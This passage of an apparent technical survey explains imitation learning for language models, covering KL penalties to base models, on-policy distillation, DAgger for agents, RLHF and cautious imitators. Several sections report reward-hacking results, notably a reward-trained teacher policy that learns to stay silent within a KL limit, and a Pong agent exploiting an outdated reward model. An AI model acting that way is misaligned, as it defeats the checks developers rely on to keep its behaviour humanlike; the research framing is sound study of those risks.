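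For a language model, the hidden information might be a writer's intentions or knowledge. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that offers cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again when asked a second time. They expect little harm when the rest of the text reveals the hidden information. A prompt that describes the outcome as a success can cause the same confusion. In the game with the boxes, adding a heading that says the player won would not move the prize, but the model would treat whichever box it picked as the right one. This limits what a user can gain by asking for text that looks like a successful expert's work.

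Ordinary compounding error shrinks as the learner gets closer to the expert, but this bias remains even if the model predicts the expert's recorded behaviour perfectly. The remedy is still close to DAgger, with an expert who knows the hidden facts, because recordings alone are not enough in general to remove the bias.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022), which Bagnell co-wrote, takes up the problem. In its version of the slot machines, behaviour cloning sometimes repeated its first random choice indefinitely and was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 steps. A small change in how noisy the feedback was, or how often the expert erred, could make it fail where it had succeeded. Learners trained on their own actions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Swamy and colleagues prove that such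 learners match the expert's average performance in the long run, provided that they can eventually infer the hidden facts from the history and can recover from early mistakes. A conversation may meet both conditions if the user corrects a false statement, but a long document in which the statement goes unnoticed may meet neither.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often penalise it for moving away from the *base model*, the imitator they started with. They measure how far it has moved by the *KL divergence*, KL(π‖β), which is the average of log(π/β) over the choices of the new policy π, where β is the base model. They hope that a policy close to an imitator of people will also write much as people do.

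*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a policy that stays close to a base model may not stay close to the people the model imitates. Suppose people never take some action, and the base model gives it a probability of 1%. By the usual training measure, the model fits people almost perfectly. A policy identical to the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

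Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, with more weight on simpler ones. For every hypothesis about how people behave, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that they will maximize reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. After the event, a policy trained on reward can act as the second hypothesis predicts, and its total divergence from the imitator will be about 20 bits however long it continues. More training data helps only by making the simplest event that has not yet occurred more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

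Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment, because real language models are not ideal Bayesian reasoners. They used Mixtral as the base model and trained a policy to play a teacher, rewarding it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited the policy's total KL divergence from the base model in each conversation. With a limit of 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply earned a middling reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, and continuing the pattern added very little. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the base model's teacher 89% of the time.

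The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch an imitator to a simple, nonhuman pattern with little penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the theorem's further premise that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. The danger comes from the reinforcement learning, not from imitation itself. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

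As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model, based on the imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The probabilities can then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator queries the demonstrator for help. As long as the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model.

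Such caution could also limit a model to what people can do. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another argued that people can judge unfamiliar results better than unfamiliar behaviour. For example, they could reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues partly concede the objection, and expect their method to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best possible.

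## Correcting a model on its own outputs

The writers of existing text can't serve as DAgger's expert, so developers of language models get corrections from a stronger model or from human raters, often through a *reward model* trained to predict the raters' judgements. The main methods differ in the source of the text, the judge and the kind of feedback the judge gives.

| Method | Who produces the sequence | Who judges it | What the judge supplies |
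|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (behaviour cloning on chosen examples) | A human writer or a teacher model | The same writer or teacher | The next token after the demonstrator's own prefix |
| DAgger | Expert and learner at first, later the learner | The expert | The right action in each situation |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | A teacher model | A score for each token |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | The learner | People, through a reward model fitted to their comparisons | A preference, converted into a score for the whole output |

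### A teacher that scores every token

*Distillation* trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. In the older form, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, which is behaviour cloning with a model as the demonstrator. In *on-policy distillation*, the student learns from its own text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), which names DAgger as an inspiration, sets out the training loop:

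1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each answer in a single pass and returns the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token earns a reward: the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely, and the student writes new answers.

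This reduces the *reverse KL divergence* at each token,

KL(π_θ ‖ π_teacher) = E[log π_θ(x_{t+1} | x_{1..t}) − log π_teacher(x_{t+1} | x_{1..t})],

where π_θ is the student and the average runs over text that the student writes. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. The reward ignores the token's effect on later ones.

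The lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model. The fine-tuned model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that more fine-tuning would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation for the same gain. The higher figure includes the computation a teacher would use to write the extra examples. Both figures depend on extrapolating the fine-tuning curve to 2 million prompts, because the lab did not train on that many.

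The lab also cites results from Qwen3's developers, who started from a distilled model that scored 55.0% on the same problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Reinforcement learning is slower partly because it gives one reward for a whole answer. But distillation needs a teacher that already has the skill, and reinforcement learning can find strategies that no available teacher has learned.

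One of the lab's examples is a word problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning but did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what the student had already written. The scores therefore discourage the original mistake but don't encourage the student to notice it later and go back. Ross and Bagnell's example of a car in free fall shows the same weakness.

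A teacher that only scores what the student tries also struggles to teach it anything new. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training teachers to close an eight-item list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, an error the students almost never made. After 42 steps with reverse KL, the students' error rate had risen by less than 0.05 percentage points. *Forward KL* is closer to DAgger because it trains the student on the tokens the teacher would choose at the same points. With forward KL, the error rate rose by 13 to 23 points.

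Under reverse KL, training pushes on a token roughly in proportion to the probability the student already gives it. This delays the error but doesn't prevent it, and 3 of 8 runs with one student model learned it over 210 steps. It should also make the student slower to learn useful moves it rarely makes, such as stopping to say that an earlier step was wrong.

### DAgger for software agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAgger to models that repair software. It treats a whole turn as one action, in which the agent may reason and then search files or edit code. Either the teacher or the student takes each turn, and the teacher's share shrinks as training goes on. The teacher's turns help early in training because a weak student working alone soon reaches a dead end, where further advice is of little use.

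The students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported on GitHub. They beat on-policy distillation, the strongest alternative tested, by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. Each gain is 17 or 18 of the 466 tasks used, so chance may account for part of it.

A separate measurement gives more direct evidence of distribution shift. It tracked how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student itself had reached. When the student was fine-tuned on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

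Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, call compounding error an "incomplete" explanation of why on-policy distillation goes wrong for agents. The usual explanation is that the student's mistakes lead it into situations so unfamiliar that the teacher's scores become unreliable. Zhao and Yu found the situations where an untrained student disagreed most with its teacher, and had the teacher continue from each one eight times. The teacher succeeded more often than the student had from the same situations: 44.2% against 39.9% on simulated household tasks, 10.2% against 6.1% on shopping, and 27.5% against 18.6% on science experiments.

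Yet students trained on this teacher's scores ran out of turns in a third of their test episodes on household and science tasks, and in more than half on shopping tasks. Zhao and Yu attribute this to scoring one token at a time. Another search is reasonable at any given moment, so the teacher doesn't penalize it, and the student keeps searching until it runs out of turns.

Their remedy shows the teacher one of its own successful takeovers, records how the teacher's scores change, and trains it to give the same scores without seeing the takeover. Success rates averaged 12.8 points above the best of three rival methods. The remedy resembles Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe, which also lets the expert finish a run to see what an action leads to. However, most takeovers failed, and the takeovers' advantage over the student was only 4 to 9 points. Compounding error may therefore still be part of the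 explanation.

### Preferences instead of corrections

People who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, in an early form of RLHF. People watched pairs of clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices through

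P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trained the policy to earn a high predicted reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When they all came from the start, the learner moved on to situations that the reward model had never seen. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The distribution shift affects the reward model as well as the policy, and the remedy, as in DAgger, is to keep collecting labels in the situations the learner now reaches. The similarity is only structural, since Christiano and colleagues do not cite DAgger.

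### Bagnell's doubt about recovery

Bagnell has questioned whether RLHF helps language models for the same reason that DAgger helps a driver. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and colleagues note that the standard argument for interaction is that learners can observe their mistakes and learn to recover. They doubt that this applies to RLHF "unless we somehow give a language model the ability to backtrack". A model can only add tokens, so its mistakes stay in the text.

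They also point out a puzzle about RLHF for language models. It often fits a reward model to a fixed set of human comparisons and then trains the policy against that model, with no new human judgement at the second stage. *Offline* methods fit the policy directly to the comparisons, so they should lose no information, yet they usually do worse.

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. Suppose every reward model scores a text ξ by its log-probability under some policy, so that r(ξ) = log π(ξ), and every policy has such a reward model. Finding the reward model that best fits the comparisons is then the same as finding the best-fitting policy, π̂. The reinforcement-learning stage looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward plus entropy, H(π), which measures how widely it spreads its probability:

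E[log π̂(ξ)] + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ π̂),

where the average is over texts written by π. The right-hand side is largest when π = π̂, so reinforcement learning only returns the policy that direct fitting would have found. The proof assumes that both stages find the exact optimum.

They trained models to summarise text offline and online, using the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm. The offline version trained directly on the comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the model trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results, and the online version's win rate was usually 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

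Several explanations did poorly in further tests. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the advantage of online training did not come from extra samples making training easier. Online training also improved on the offline model when all the reward model's training data came from a single model, so the advantage did not depend on that data being varied.

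Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing a good one. A simple judge takes less data to learn. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all policies. As evidence, they point to a reward model much smaller than the writing model, which picked out good summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the writing model.

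If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The advantage shrank to about 1% at most when the summaries were only two words long, and it vanished when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary written by a person. Judging by ROUGE-L in effect requires having the reference, and a model that had it could copy it.

The two-word test also fits the older explanation, because errors have little room to compound in such a short text. The ROUGE-L test distinguishes the two explanations better, since it did not shorten the summaries and any benefit from learning to recover should have remained. Still, these experiments cover only one task and one family of models. The puzzle about information also doesn't arise for on-policy distillation, where the teacher gives a new judgement on everything the student writes.

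The remark about backtracking applies better to summaries than to long reasoning. A kart cannot undo a swerve, but it can recover by steering back. Similarly, a language model can write that an earlier step was wrong and continue from the corrected version. In a summary, the mistake still makes the text worse, even if the model corrects it later. If only the final answer or a working program matters, a corrected mistake may do no harm beyond adding some tokens. Zhao and Yu's teacher sometimes finished tasks from a student's worst positions without erasing anything.

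*Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Bagnell co-supervised, treats a robot's torque and a language model's token as the same kind of decision and warns that small errors can carry either system outside its training data. But it attributes the value of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning to the generation-verification gap.

### When nobody knows the right action

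Some tasks, such as designing a city's transit system, are too hard for a person either to demonstrate or to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for these tasks in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the learner answer them, and the person combines the answers. For example, to apply a shuffling rule 2k times to an item, the person can ask one copy to apply it k times and another to apply it k more times to the result. The learner then trains to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant in the next round.

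As in DAgger, the expert responds to what the current learner produces and has to keep providing labels as the learner changes. Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to stand in for the person, and had to update it continuously because the learner's answers kept changing. They describe other methods as related but do not cite DAgger.

Here, a flawed learner helps produce its own training data, and its first answers are random. The proposers reply that the person can answer the easiest questions alone, and that the learner copies those answers and can then help with slightly harder questions. Errors can still build up, because each harder level of question needs several correct answers from the level below.

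Amplification learned five algorithmic puzzles almost as fast as training on the true answers did. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments give no evidence that people can split up messy real problems this way. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the model together also inspect the model during training.

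### When a mistake is permanent

DAgger lets a flawed learner act to find out where it goes wrong. This is harmless in a video game, and usually in text, because a developer can discard a bad answer and run the prompt again. It stops being harmless when an agent sends an email to a customer. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues discuss Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper and the DAgger paper, and object that all earlier formal work assumes an environment that can restart. That assumption holds for a driving program that gets a new car after each crash, but not for an imitator of a sales representative, since nobody can restart a relationship with a client. When a restart is impossible, the recovery cost u can be as large as everything left in the run.

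Their answer is the cautious imitator already described, which asks for help more often the more its hypotheses disagree. The demonstrator's choice then takes effect, whereas in later rounds of DAgger the expert's answer may only go into the training data. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rare:

E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Here θ_t is the probability of a request at step t, |A| is the number of possible actions, and w is the imitator's initial weight on the true demonstrator. A smaller α makes the imitator consider more hypotheses. Events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also provably stay unlikely with the imitator.

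In a simulated travel agency, clients quit if their restaurant recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. Over 20 runs, the imitator made on average 487 requests in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. The theorem puts no useful limit on requests in a run of that length, because its right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ with the simulation's 17 actions, α = 10⁻¹⁴ and about half a million equally weighted hypotheses.

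Both guarantees also require realizability. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often infeasible and hope that a close approximation would be enough. In his 2024 talk, Bagnell traced compounding error to the failure of this condition, so the proof does not cover the learners he was concerned about.
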